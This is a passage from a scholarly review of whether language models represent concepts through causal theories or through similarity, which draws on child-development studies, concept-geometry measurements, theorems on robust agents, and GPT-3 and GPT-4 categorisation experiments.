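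Young children already distinguish principled properties from merely typical ones. In *The development of principled connections and kind representations*, Haward, Wagner and colleagues (2018) tested 76 children aged four to seven and 36 adults. A puppet would say, for example, that most school buses are yellow. The experimenter then showed a bus of another colour and asked whether there was something wrong with it. Participants almost never said so when an object lacked a merely typical property, but they often did when it lacked a principled one, as with a watch that doesn't tell time. Four-year-olds drew the distinction as sharply as adults.

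This is hard to explain by association. The strength of an association depends on how often two things occur together. Most school buses are yellow and most watches tell time. If the two properties are equally common, the associations should be equally strong, so their strength cannot explain why only one absence is a defect. Haward and colleagues compare the problem to David Hume's question of how anyone gets from what is the case to what ought to be. According to Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, the claim in this literature is that associative learning cannot acquire the distinction, and Prasada has suggested that an associative mechanism may be unable even to represent it.

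An experiment with invented kinds strengthens the case. In *The Formal Structure of Kind Representations*, Haward, Carey and Prasada (2021) introduced 510 adults to creatures and objects with names like "blick". Participants who read that a blick "has fur because it is a blick" tended to think that something was wrong with a blick that had no fur. Those who read that almost all blicks have fur did not. Neither group had any experience of blicks or had been told what a blick should be like. The researchers conclude that the distinction is part of the form of every concept of a kind, so the concept has a place for principled properties before people know what those properties are.

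The same experiment suggests how a network could acquire the distinction, since a single sentence was enough to convey it. English has many such sentences. Haward and colleagues allow that children may get evidence from hearing that dogs are "supposed to" have four legs, or that something has four legs because it's a dog. A network could learn that properties described in one of these ways are usually described in the others too, and extend the pattern to blicks. Haward, Carey and Prasada object that such sentences can't be the only source, because someone has to recognise a principled connection before putting it into words. That is a good objection to a theory of how humans came to have the distinction, but it has much less force for a network, which learns from people who already have it. The strong claim about representation also looks doubtful. Hu and colleagues found the distinction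 in GPT-4's judgments, though not reliably in older models, and *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) reports it in all twelve models tested.

A principled connection between a kind and a property is not the same as a causal one. Deer ticks carry Lyme disease, and the connection is causal, but there is nothing wrong with a tick that doesn't carry it. Haward and colleagues think people probably expect a thing's hidden essence to explain its principled properties in particular, which would connect the distinction to essentialism. But a network could sort properties into the two groups correctly without representing any essence that produces them.

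### Passing on what other people discovered

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues raise a different objection in *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik 2023). They argue that language models are "cultural technologies", tools that help people pass on what others have learned, and that the usual debate about whether the models are intelligent agents misses this. A library can contain an excellent account of how viruses cause flu, but the account comes from researchers who investigated viruses.

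Children, on the other hand, find out about causes for themselves. They form hypotheses and test them by intervening, according to research by Gopnik and others that Bareinboim and colleagues cite. A toddler with an unfamiliar toy may press every button until one plays music. If nobody has written about that toy, a system that can only transmit what people have written should fail to find that button.

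Gopnik's view already assumes that text describes interventions, so pointing this out doesn't answer the argument. On that view, a model can sound as if it understands causes because people have put their causal discoveries into words. But a concept learned from others can still have theory structure. Few adults have tested whether a virus causes fever; they learned it from a teacher or a doctor. Their concept of flu has theory structure because they use the causal link to decide who has flu. A network that had copied a causal graph from its training text, and used it in the same way, would have theory structure too. To conclude that networks hold only similarity structure because they only transmit what people have discovered, the sceptic has to add that networks copy people's sentences about causes without copying the causal relations those sentences describe.

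The better reply to Gopnik is that models can also be trained by acting. When a coding agent changes one line of an unfamiliar program, runs it and reads the error message, it does much the same as the toddler with the toy. The subtitle of the 2023 paper refers to what models cannot do "(yet)". The paper's argument fits a model that has learned only from text and images better than one that has also had this kind of practice. Experiments still need to test whether that practice gives a model a general ability to discover causes or only makes it good at fixing programs.

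### Measurements of concept geometry

The arguments so far concern what a network could learn from its training. Other studies measure which concepts a network represents as close together, often called its concept geometry, and compare the result with people's judgments.

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, used three tasks to estimate the similarities people see among 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. The tasks were listing features, choosing which of two words is closer in meaning to a third, and rating the similarity of pairs from 1 to 7. The feature lists came from Belgian students working in Dutch and the other judgments from Americans years later, yet distances estimated from one task accounted for 72 to 96 percent of the variation in distances from another. GPT-3 and other models of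 the time gave fairly humanlike answers on each task, but their answers were less consistent across tasks than people's. This might suggest that a model's answers about lizards, for example, did not all come from a single concept. The models are now several generations old, so the finding is mainly of historical interest.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared categories in more than 40 models with human ones. It clustered each model's vectors for 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic 1970s experiments, then scored the clusters against the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average was about 0.45 for the models' initial embeddings and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Agreement was much weaker on typicality, such as how good an example of a bird a robin or a bat is. Most models' correlations with people's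 typicality ratings were below 0.2.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, got much closer agreement with a different method. They gave the open model LLaMA3-70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite", preceded by a few worked examples, and recorded its activations as it produced the word. With 24 examples, it got 89 percent of the words exactly right. The similarities among its concepts had also stabilized by then, correlating at 0.97 with those it formed with 120 examples. Similarities computed from the activations correlated at 0.78 with human ratings of word pairs, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

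These results conflict less than they seem to. Suresh and colleagues changed the task and compared answers, so they measured the concept in use. Xu and colleagues measured the encoded concept by keeping the task the same and changing the examples. The poor typicality scores in Shani and colleagues come from the vectors that models start with for each word, before context has affected them. Later layers may well encode what a robin is like.

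Closer agreement with people's categories would still not show that networks hold causal structure. In Shani and colleagues' test, Word2Vec and GloVe matched those categories about as well as recent language models did at their best layers. These two older methods build word vectors by tracking which words occur near each other, so co-occurrence is enough to produce a match that close.

The human ratings are also the wrong standard for testing whether a network holds causal structure. In the Princeton experiment on mutated and matured creatures, the cause of the change affected what students thought a creature was, but hardly affected how typical they found it. So a network could reproduce the typicality ratings perfectly without containing the information needed to recover the membership ratings. Ratings of deeper likeness would not settle the question either, because a similarity model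 can count ancestry as a feature.

For the same reason, human-like geometry is no evidence that a network lacks causal structure. The Princeton students gave both sets of ratings in the same session, so whatever they knew about causes did not prevent them from judging typicality by appearance.

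## The case that networks learn causal structure, alone or mixed with similarity

The case that networks hold causal structure starts with how they learn. Psychologists developed one version of it before language models existed, to explain how a child could come to answer "raccoon" without first having a theory of biology.

### Theory-like behaviour from ordinary learning

Rogers and McClelland (2008), in *Précis of Semantic Cognition*, argue that a network can behave as if it had a theory even though no part of it is a theory. Their small network, based on a design by David Rumelhart, has one input unit for each item, such as canary, and one for each relation, such as "can". When "canary" and "can" are on, the network should turn on the output units for growing, moving, flying and singing. Because every item has its own input unit, a canary starts out no more like a robin than like a rose.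 Training adjusts the connections slightly after each error, and each item gradually gets its own pattern of activity in a middle layer.

These patterns depend heavily on coherent covariation, the tendency of groups of properties to occur together. Wings, feathers and flying go together, whereas redness occurs in roses, robins and salmon, which have little else in common. Similar patterns for robins and canaries reduce the network's errors about wings, feathers and flying all at once, while similar patterns for red things reduce only its errors about colour.

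In one simulation, the researchers imitated a child who sees an animal's colour every time but learns about its insides and behaviour only now and then. After 500 passes through the data, the network grouped the rose with the robin and salmon, and the daisy with the canary and sunfish. With more of the same training, it regrouped them into plants and animals. Children's ideas about living things also reorganise between the ages of four and ten, which some psychologists had taken as a sign that children were changing their theories.

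The exemplar model could answer "raccoon" only if someone gave ancestry a heavy weight. This network learns its weights from experience, which explains something the similarity accounts left out. But coherent covariation does not indicate which feature causes the other. Wings and flying would occur together just as reliably if flying produced wings, so the regrouped network improves on the earlier similarity models but is still one of them.

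Rogers and McClelland discuss a version of Keil's raccoon experiment in which some children heard that the raccoon was wearing a skunk costume, others that someone had dyed it, and others that an injection when it was young made it grow up looking and smelling like a skunk. Older children tended to call it a skunk only in the injection story, so how the change happened mattered to them. Rogers and McClelland suggest that a network could learn this distinction if its response to an event also depended on earlier events. For example, a child whose friend dresses up as Dracula can predict what will happen when the costume comes off only by keeping track of who is underneath. The child has also heard about tadpoles becoming frogs, which makes the injection story resemble natural growth.

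They did not simulate any of this. Their closest example was a 1997 simulation by Munakata and colleagues, in which a simple network learned to keep representing an object hidden behind a screen because the object reappeared when the screen moved. Language models meet the basic requirement, since their activations late in a story can depend on what happened earlier.

Rogers and McClelland decline to call the result a theory. Scientists write their theories down and can show the steps from premises to conclusions, whereas the network's knowledge is spread across its connections. They also see no need to treat causal knowledge differently from other knowledge. But theory structure doesn't require written principles. If a network treats a dyed stripe differently from one that grew naturally, because of how each came about, then causes determine what it classifies as a skunk, however it stores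 the information.

### Why prediction might favour causes

A more general argument is that causal models are a cheap way to predict well in many different circumstances. Suppose flu is common in winter and rare in summer, but affects people in the same way all year:

| Probability | Winter | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Fever, given flu | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fever, given no flu | 0.10 | 0.10 |
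| Fever | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Flu, given fever | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Flu, given no fever | 0.053 | 0.0045 |

The top three rows describe the situation from cause to effect, and the bottom three from effect to cause. For a single season, both descriptions use three numbers and predict equally well. Across seasons, only one of the top three numbers changes, but all of the bottom three do. For 100 different towns and seasons, a learner would need 102 numbers to work from cause to effect and 300 to work the other way. This difference could favor the causal direction even if the learner was never rewarded for learning about causes.

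The saving from finding causes that stay the same depends on variety in the data, which text from many places and periods provides. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) notes that a language model's prediction error depends in an almost law-like way on model size, the amount of data and training compute, but that the data must also vary enough. On this argument, a larger model trained on more varied text should gain more from finding such causes.

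Networks sometimes find a description much shorter than a list of cases, though not always the shortest one. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a network that Nanda and colleagues trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. The network first memorised examples and later switched to a general method, placing the numbers on a circle and adding them there. According to *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), Elmoznino and colleagues have shown that next-token prediction can favour simple predictors that a model infers from examples in its prompt. However, a simple predictor need not be causal.

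*CausalNTP* (2026) proves a closer link between simplicity and causes, but for a modified kind of training. This training presents the same events in causal order and in a jumbled order, and pushes the model's predictions for the jumbled version towards those for the ordered one. The smallest circuit that succeeds is the causal predictor, which uses only a variable's direct causes. Including counterfactual examples in the training data mattered most. Ordinary pretraining doesn't pair its texts this way, and the researchers did not test whether larger models or more data would help with natural language.

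Pretraining also scores one prediction at a time. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) points out that compressing the next token well doesn't account for what happens when a model keeps predicting from its own outputs. People predicting the results of an action usually care about effects several steps later.

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) partly answers the sceptics' complaint that a model only reads about interventions. In its experiments, systems trained only on recorded data could learn strategies for discovering causes and use them when they could later act, particularly with the help of explanations. The researchers still expect active training to produce strategies that work more widely.

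### What good decisions reveal

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if an agent makes good decisions under a large enough set of distribution shifts, a causal model of its environment can be reconstructed from those decisions.

In their setting, an agent makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the environment, which is a causal graph. Each shift is an intervention that sets a variable to a fixed value or changes it by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as swapping yes and no. A shift can also be a mixture, in which one intervention happens with some probability and another happens otherwise. The agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot retrain. A doctor faces a similar problem when she moves to a ward where the patients have already had a treatment that cured some diseases and caused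 side effects.

The proof makes two main assumptions. The agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine the payoff, and the best decision must depend on what the environment is like. The second assumption is needed because if one choice were always best, an agent could make it without knowing anything about the environment.

An invented case shows how the reconstruction works. A doctor must decide whether to give a drug to a whole group of patients she has not seen. The drug earns 4 points for each patient with flu and loses 1 point for each patient without it, so she should prescribe it if more than 20 percent have flu. A researcher tells her that a fraction q of the patients were made to attend a crowded party, and that an intervention has made flu impossible for the rest. As the researcher raises q, the doctor starts prescribing at q = 0.5, so the chance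 of flu after a party must be 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. When the researcher replaces the party with an evening at home, she starts prescribing at q = 0.8, so the chance of flu after an evening at home must be 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25.

The doctor has only said whether she would prescribe a drug, but her answers imply that parties raise the chance of flu from 25 to 40 percent. If she always makes the best possible decision, those figures are correct. Richens and Everitt show that by asking enough questions of this kind, one can recover every causal arrow and probability among the variables that affect the payoff, including variables the agent never observes. This holds unless the environment's probabilities are very finely tuned.

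Real agents make mistakes, so a second theorem allows for regret, the difference between the agent's average payoff and the best possible one. The reconstruction is then approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to regret when regret is small, and it may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can work out good decisions for any of these shifts.

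This result is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues. Observations of one unchanging environment almost never determine the effects of every intervention, but the best decisions across all these shifts almost always do. An agent that has only such observations therefore cannot generally make good decisions across all the shifts unless it also makes correct assumptions, as Richens and Everitt accept. Rewarding an agent across many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, but the agent cannot learn one that its training data do not determine.

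### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem is hard to apply to language models mainly because it requires an agent to cope with interventions on every relevant variable, and no benchmark score establishes that a model can. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still reveal some causal knowledge, but their theorems don't quantify it. The theorems also recover the effects of interventions, not the answers to counterfactual questions such as whether Ted would have escaped cancer without asbestos.

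Another objection appears in *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum. The agent receives a direct description of each shift, whereas real agents have to find out through their senses what has changed. Richens and Everitt argue that handling a known shift is strictly easier than handling an unknown one, so the harder task requires at least as much knowledge. The objection also matters less for a language model that reads a transformation story, because the story describes the intervention.

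The post also raises a more serious objection by comparing the theorem with a result in decision theory. An observer can derive a utility function from someone's consistent bets even if that person never calculates utilities. Similarly, an observer may be able to derive a causal graph from an agent's decisions even if the agent doesn't use one internally. The theorem is therefore about the concept in use, meaning the pattern in the agent's answers. It doesn't guarantee that a researcher would find a separate causal model among the activations, which some oversight methods would need.

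Later work relaxes the assumption that decisions leave the environment alone. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a similar result for agents whose actions change their surroundings, such as a robot in a factory. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that pursue goals with many steps. If an action leads to some outcome with probability P, an observer can recover P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

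√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and 1 − δ is the share of the best possible success rate that it is sure to achieve. For P = 0.5, the maximum error is 0.1 for an agent that achieves the best possible success rate on goals of up to 51 steps. It is also 0.1 for an agent that achieves only a quarter of the best possible rate on goals of up to 201 steps. An agent that can handle long tasks must therefore have an accurate model of what actions do, even if it often fails.

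Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing useful can be recovered from an agent that optimises only the immediate outcome of its first action. This theorem doesn't apply directly to next-token prediction, which resembles such a task, because a predictor outputs probabilities instead of choosing actions. The positive result is more relevant to coding agents with long tasks, although it assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment, which is rarely possible in programming.

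### From behaviour to an inner model

The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein argue that evidence from inside some networks should change how we interpret the behaviour of others. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. A probe on its activations classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 percent. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. So a network trained only to predict moves had built a model of the board, whose state determines which moves are legal, and used that model to make its predictions.

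Musker and Pavlick found that GPT-4's judgments about artifacts such as mops followed a pattern that a causal theory of human concepts predicts. They do not conclude that GPT-4 builds causal models, because they had only its answers as evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that other researchers have already found world models inside networks, so GPT-4's answers may be signs of an internal causal model too.

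Othello-GPT makes that conclusion only slightly more plausible. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that the rules of Othello work like a grammar, permitting some moves and forbidding others, and that a model of the board may not be good evidence for models of physical causes. They also cite Vafa and colleagues, who found that networks can do well on existing tests while their internal models vary in coherence. GPT-4 is also a different network with different training. To show that a causal model produces GPT-4's answers about mops, researchers would have to find that model in the network and edit it, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT's model of the board.

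### Both structures in one network

If a model proves a previously unproved theorem, it has reasoned from explicit principles to a new conclusion, which is hard to explain if it has only similarity structure. But the proof would not show how the model stores everyday concepts such as "raccoon" and "harm," which lack the exact definitions that mathematical terms have. A model can also write out and check each step of a proof, but it may label a message harmful without writing out any reasoning. Rogers and McClelland make a similar distinction between scientific theories and the knowledge behind people's ordinary judgments. They add that people's explanations of their own judgments often differ from what produced them, so a model's written causal explanation may not describe how it reached its answer.

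The mixed position is that a network has both causal and similarity structure, and the task determines which one affects its answer. A model might reason causally to work out why a program fails but use resemblance to label a message. People seem to do something similar. The Princeton students used a creature's history to judge what it was, but hardly used it to judge what was typical.

Another of Rogers and McClelland's simulations shows how one network's answer can depend on the question. They taught the network that a maple had a made-up property, "queem", and looked at which other items it extended the property to. After 500 passes of earlier training, the property spread to all the plants, however they phrased the fact. After 2,500 passes, "can queem" still spread to all the plants, but "has queem" spread only to the other trees, and "is queem" spread unevenly among the plants and to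 some other things that looked like a maple. All of these groupings are based on similarity, so the simulation supports only part of the mixed position, which also requires that some questions lead networks to use causal information in the same way.

The way networks are trained gives some reason to expect a mixture of causal and similarity structure. In most text, predictions based on similarity match those based on causes, so a causal model helps only in the passages where they differ. A network would probably learn similarity first and keep using it wherever it worked well enough.

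The mixed position is the easiest of the three to believe and the hardest to test, because almost any result can be made to fit it afterwards. Its defenders need to say in advance which tasks will bring out which structure. They might predict that surgery will change a model's answer to "What is this animal?" but not to "What does it look like?" They also need to distinguish switching from blending. A model that answers "raccoon" 60 percent of the time may reason causally about some stories and go by appearance in others, or it may weigh both in every story. A model that switches should give confident answers of both kinds, while one that blends should be uncertain throughout. The two signals may also share the same activations, which would make it hard to remove one and leave the other.

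### Where the positions disagree

The three positions make different predictions on six points. A model that succeeds on one may fail on another. For example, it might name altered animals correctly because its training data described Keil's raccoon, but still estimate the effects of interventions from correlations.

| Point | Similarity only | Causal theories | Both, depending on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
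| Naming after change | The answer depends on the final features and on any similar stories in the training text | The answer depends on what caused the change | The cause affects what the thing is called more than what it seems typical of |
| Kind against frequency | Equally common properties count equally | Properties that belong to the kind count separately from common ones | The distinction appears when the question is about defects, less when it is about likelihood |
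| Causal judgment | Estimates follow correlations | Estimates follow the causal graph | Estimates follow the graph mainly when the problem states it |
| Internal mechanism | Only resemblance in the activations affects the answer | Editing the encoded causes changes the answer | Both affect the answer, by amounts that vary with the prompt |
| Transfer to new questions | The model fails where it has read nothing similar | The model can predict interventions that nobody has described | The model succeeds on some tasks, perhaps mainly with written reasoning |
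| Use in oversight | A monitor detects requests that resemble known harmful ones | A monitor can detect what a request would bring about | A monitor's reliability depends on which signal it reads |

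## Whether models look past appearance when they say what a thing is

A system that classifies by resemblance should call Keil's altered raccoon a skunk, while one that reasons about causes should call it a raccoon. In *You are what you're for*, Zhang, She and colleagues (2023) gave similar stories from seven psychology papers to two language models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and the open multilingual model BLOOM. In some stories, an animal or object is transformed. In others, an animal grows up among another species, as Edith the calf did on the pig farm.

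The researchers took stories from Keil, from Gelman and Wellman, and from Hampton and colleagues. They also used the purpose stories from Rose and Nichols (2019, 2020), upbringing stories from a cross-cultural study by Waxman and colleagues (2007), and transformation stories from Barton and Komatsu (1989). They collected 50 answers to each version of a story and counted an answer as correct if it matched what most people had said in the original study.

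| Source of the stories | Type | GPT-3 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keil | Transformation | 49% | 42% |
| Gelman and Wellman | Transformation | 37% | 75% |
| Gelman and Wellman | Upbringing | 19% | 40% |
| Waxman and colleagues | Upbringing | 7% | 27% |
| Purpose stories, 2019 | Transformation | 75% | 48% |
| Purpose stories, 2019 | Upbringing | 69% | 48% |
| Purpose stories, 2020 | Transformation | 63% | 59% |
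| Purpose stories, 2020 | Upbringing | 70% | 65% |
| Barton and Komatsu | Transformation | 72% | 2% |
| Hampton and colleagues | Transformation | 91% | 68% |

GPT-3 did badly on the classic tests, and its 49 percent on Keil's stories may even overstate its ability. The stories cover both animals and artifacts, and most people accept that the altered coffeepot has become a bird feeder. A model that always gave the new name would be right about the artifacts and wrong about the animals, so it would score 50 percent if there were equal numbers of each.

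Most people had given the altered creatures in the stories from Hampton and colleagues the new name, so a model that went by appearance would agree with them. The 91 percent on these stories is therefore not evidence of looking past appearance, and Zhang and colleagues treat it as a control.

They noticed that GPT-3 otherwise agreed with people mainly when a story stated what the thing was for or what it was made of, so they ran three new experiments that varied this information. The scores in the table come from text-curie-001, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but the new experiments used the more capable text-davinci-002, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

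### Purpose, composition and appearance

Zhang and colleagues chose four living kinds (chicken, cow, worm, bat), four non-living natural kinds (lightning, cloud, sun, soil) and four artifacts (bed, microwave, lotion, keychain). They asked GPT-3 ten times what each was for and took its most frequent answer as the thing's telos, or purpose. For a chicken, the most frequent answer was to produce eggs.

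In one story, scientists use a special procedure to turn a chicken into a worm. Afterwards the animal still looks like a chicken, but tests show that it doesn't produce eggs and only helps decompose organic matter. GPT-3 must then classify it as a chicken or a worm. Other versions change the animal's appearance but not its purpose, change both, or change neither.

Changing the purpose raised the share of answers that named the new thing by 80 percentage points, compared with only 11 points for changing the appearance. The effect of purpose was largest for artifacts and smallest for non-living natural kinds.

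The second experiment replaced the thing's purpose with its composition, again using descriptions generated by GPT-3. Its description of lightning, for example, listed electrons, protons and other charged particles. A change in composition raised the share by 0.46, and a change in appearance raised it by 0.26. Composition had its smallest effect on living kinds, 0.17 below its effect on artifacts. This is unexpected if GPT-3 acquired essentialism from people, who on the usual account attribute hidden natures to animals and not to artifacts. But chickens and cows are made of much the same materials, so a list of materials may do little to distinguish them.

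The third experiment varied all three kinds of information at once. The table gives the differences between their effects on GPT-3's answers.

| Comparison | Artifacts | Living kinds | Non-living natural kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose minus composition | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Composition minus appearance | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.43 |

Purpose clearly outweighed composition for beds and chickens, but only barely for clouds and lightning. BLOOM's effects were much weaker throughout (0.15 for purpose in the first experiment), and many of its answers were too unclear to classify.

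Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 sorts things by their essential properties and gives priority to purpose, and that language alone may therefore be enough to pass on essentialist beliefs. They did not give the new stories to people, so nobody knows how closely the weight GPT-3 gives each property matches the weight people give it. There is some reason to doubt the match for animals. In *Are we teleologically essentialist?*, Joo and Yousif replicated the main findings of Rose and Nichols, but their two further experiments found that internal changes to living things matter to people at least as much as changes in purpose.

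### Could word association give the same answers?

GPT-3 had itself generated the phrases that determined its answers. When prompted for what worms are for, it had answered that they help decompose organic matter. The story then included that phrase, followed by a question about whether the thing was a chicken or a worm. A system that had learned only which words go together could answer "worm" because it already associated that phrase with worms.

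A small calculation shows how well this fits. Suppose each phrase about purpose favours the item it came from by 11 to 1, each phrase about appearance favours the item it names by 2 to 1, and the model just multiplies the two. If the thing both acts and looks like a worm, the odds of "worm" are 22 to 1. The four versions of the story come out like this:

| The thing after the procedure | Odds of "worm" | Probability |
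|---|---|---|
| Decomposes matter, looks like a worm | 22 to 1 | 0.96 |
| Decomposes matter, looks like a chicken | 5.5 to 1 | 0.85 |
| Produces eggs, looks like a worm | 2 to 11 | 0.15 |
| Produces eggs, looks like a chicken | 1 to 22 | 0.04 |

On average, changing the purpose raises the probability of "worm" by 0.80 and changing the appearance raises it by 0.11, matching the effects the researchers found. I chose the two ratios to fit those effects, so the match doesn't show that GPT-3 works this way, only that the results don't require any belief about essences.

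Zhang and colleagues make one observation that counts against simple association. Their stories describe appearance with the name itself, as in "looked like a chicken". The word "chicken" had little effect, though one would expect it to be a very strong cue to the answer "chicken". But both names already appear in the story's opening sentence and in the question, which may cancel much of the advantage. People also tend to write that something "looked like" a chicken when it turns out not to be one.

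The story's wording may also have increased the effect of purpose. The story introduces the purpose with "After running some tests, they found", which suggests that the truth behind the appearance is about to be revealed. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because the second experiment replaced purpose with composition in the same template, and composition had a much smaller effect.

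The researchers consider the objection that GPT-3 relies only on diagnosticity, which is how strongly a feature points to one kind rather than another. They reply that transformation tasks are the classic, and arguably the best, test of essentialist thinking. GPT-3 treats things as persisting through radical change when their purpose stays the same, so they conclude that it must be sorting them by essence.

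I don't think this reply works. The two tasks have the same plot, but only Keil's requires the subject to discount strong evidence. To answer "raccoon" in Keil's task, a child has to set aside most of the diagnostic features, while GPT-3 follows the most diagnostic phrase in the chicken story.

They answer a different objection better. Neufeld's *Against Teleological Essentialism* treats purpose as only a clue to the essence and calls for experiments that vary appearance, inner nature and purpose separately. The third experiment comes close to that design. Its stories state what the thing is now made of, so GPT-3 doesn't have to infer this from the purpose. However, a list of materials isn't quite what Neufeld means by a scientific essence, for which her example is bee DNA. The reply also doesn't rule out word association, because a phrase can be a strong cue to the word "worm" without being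 a clue to anything inside a worm.

Three of the same researchers, Rose, Zhang and Gerstenberg, later tested diagnosticity properly, but in people, in *Teleological properties matter more for categorization*. They introduced 100 participants to invented creatures, such as Vulpans and Zerps, that each had one biological, one behavioural, one social and one purposeful property. Exposure to toxic waste then replaced one of a creature's properties with the matching property of another creature. On a seven-point scale, replacing the purpose moved ratings 0.4 to 0.9 points further towards the other creature than replacing any other property did.

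The researchers measured diagnosticity by having three small language models complete sentences such as "An animal that makes honey is a ...". A property is highly diagnostic if a model puts nearly all its probability on one completion. Using scores from the model that best tracked people's ratings, diagnosticity no longer predicted the ratings after controlling for whether the property was a purpose, but purpose still predicted them. The invented names also matter, because nobody has read about Vulpans. The researchers have not checked the role of diagnosticity in GPT-3's answers about chickens and worms, where the check is needed more.

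The explanations would be easier to tell apart if the stories varied the history but kept the final features the same. Every story could end with a thing that looks like a worm and decomposes organic matter. In one version, the scientists have fitted a chicken with a rubber skin and a device that does the decomposing. In another, the chicken's body has slowly reorganised itself. If GPT-3 bases its answer on the phrases that describe the final thing, it should give the same answer to both.

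### Mops, pencils and whistles

*Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (Musker and Pavlick, 2023) comes closer to this design, because some of its stories about household objects change an object's history but not the object itself. Chaigneau, Barsalou and Sloman (2004) wrote the stories to test HIPE theory, their causal account of artifact concepts, in an experiment with people.

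The theory's causal graph has four causes and an outcome. An object's design history affects its physical structure, and a user's goal affects what the user does with the object. The structure and the action together produce the outcome, such as a dry floor. History and goal are therefore distant causes, which affect the outcome through structure and action.

In the basic mop story, Jane wants to wipe up a water spill, so she makes something out of thick cloth and a four-foot stick. John later finds it, thinks it would be good for a spill, and presses the cloth against the water. Four other versions each spoil one cause:

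- **History:** nobody designs the object. While Jane is clearing the attic, the cloth gets stuck to a stick by accident.
- **Goal:** John is looking for food and picks the object up without thinking.
- **Structure:** the stick has plastic bags on the end instead of cloth.
- **Action:** John presses the bare wooden end against the water.

In the pencil story, the object is a lightly burned stick, and in the whistle story, it is a seashell with a broken tip. After each story, the subject rates three things from 1 to 7. For the mop story, these are how likely it is that John wiped up the spill, how well the story illustrates a mop's function, and how appropriate it is to call the object a mop.

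The main prediction is about screening off, which happens when knowing a nearer cause makes a more distant one irrelevant. Suppose that 90 percent of the objects people make for mopping are absorbent, but only 20 percent of the things that get stuck to sticks by accident are. Suppose also that an absorbent object cleans up a spill with probability 0.95, and any other object with probability 0.05.

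Someone who knows only an object's history should use it to estimate the chance of a clean floor. That chance is (0.9 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.05) = 0.86 for an object made for mopping and (0.2 × 0.95) + (0.8 × 0.05) = 0.23 for an accidental one.

Now suppose the person also learns that the object has absorbent cloth on the end. The chance is 0.95 in both cases. History mattered only as evidence about the structure, and the structure is no longer in doubt. In symbols:

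P(outcome | structure, history) = P(outcome | structure)

The reverse doesn't hold, because someone who knows that Jane built the object for mopping still has good reason to ask whether she used cloth or plastic bags. All the stories describe the structure and the action, so spoiling the history or the goal should matter much less than spoiling the structure or the action.

Musker and Pavlick gave GPT-4 the same instructions and warm-up questions as the human participants, and kept its earlier answers in its context as it went through the stories. The warm-up included four worked examples about garden forks and hangers. In the examples with the answer "yes", the object had the right history, structure and use, so GPT-4 couldn't have learned from those examples which of the three matters most.

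GPT-4's answers correlated with people's at 0.88 when it answered yes or no, and at 0.92 when it used the seven-point scale. GPT-3's correlations were 0.81 and 0.67. A later version of the study, *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in LLMs* (Musker and Pavlick, 2024), gives the differences behind these correlations. The next table shows how far the average rating fell below the basic story's rating when one cause was spoiled.

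| Cause spoiled | Outcome: people | Outcome: GPT-4 | Outcome: GPT-3 | Name: people | Name: GPT-4 | Name: GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.4 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| Goal | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| Structure | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Action | 3.6 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 4.4 |

GPT-4's ratings are very close to people's, including in how they differ between the questions. In both sets of ratings, misusing a mop ruins the outcome but does much less to stop the object being a mop.

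GPT-3 rated an accidental history as worse for the outcome than plastic bags, which makes little causal sense when the story says the object has thick cloth on the end. Its trouble with rating scales may explain some of this. But on yes-or-no questions, it still ranked history against structure, and goal against action, as the theory predicts in only four of six comparisons, where guessing would get three. Its answers to the three questions correlated with one another at 0.93 or more, so it seems to have responded to how odd a story was in general, whatever the question. Five other ways of presenting the stories did not bring its answers closer to people's. Falcon-40B, an open model in the 2024 version, showed no clear causal pattern either.

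GPT-3 could give the relevant fact about an object when asked, but it still failed to give that fact the right weight in a story. In a separate check, it correctly answered 13 of 15 simple questions about mops, pencils and whistles, and it answered that a mop made of unabsorbent material would not work.

The judgments about mops came from text-davinci-002, the same version of GPT-3 that appeared to put purpose first in the chicken experiments. If it had a causal theory of what makes a thing the kind it is, we would expect some sign of that theory in these judgments. The lack of one makes the word-association explanation of the chicken results more likely.

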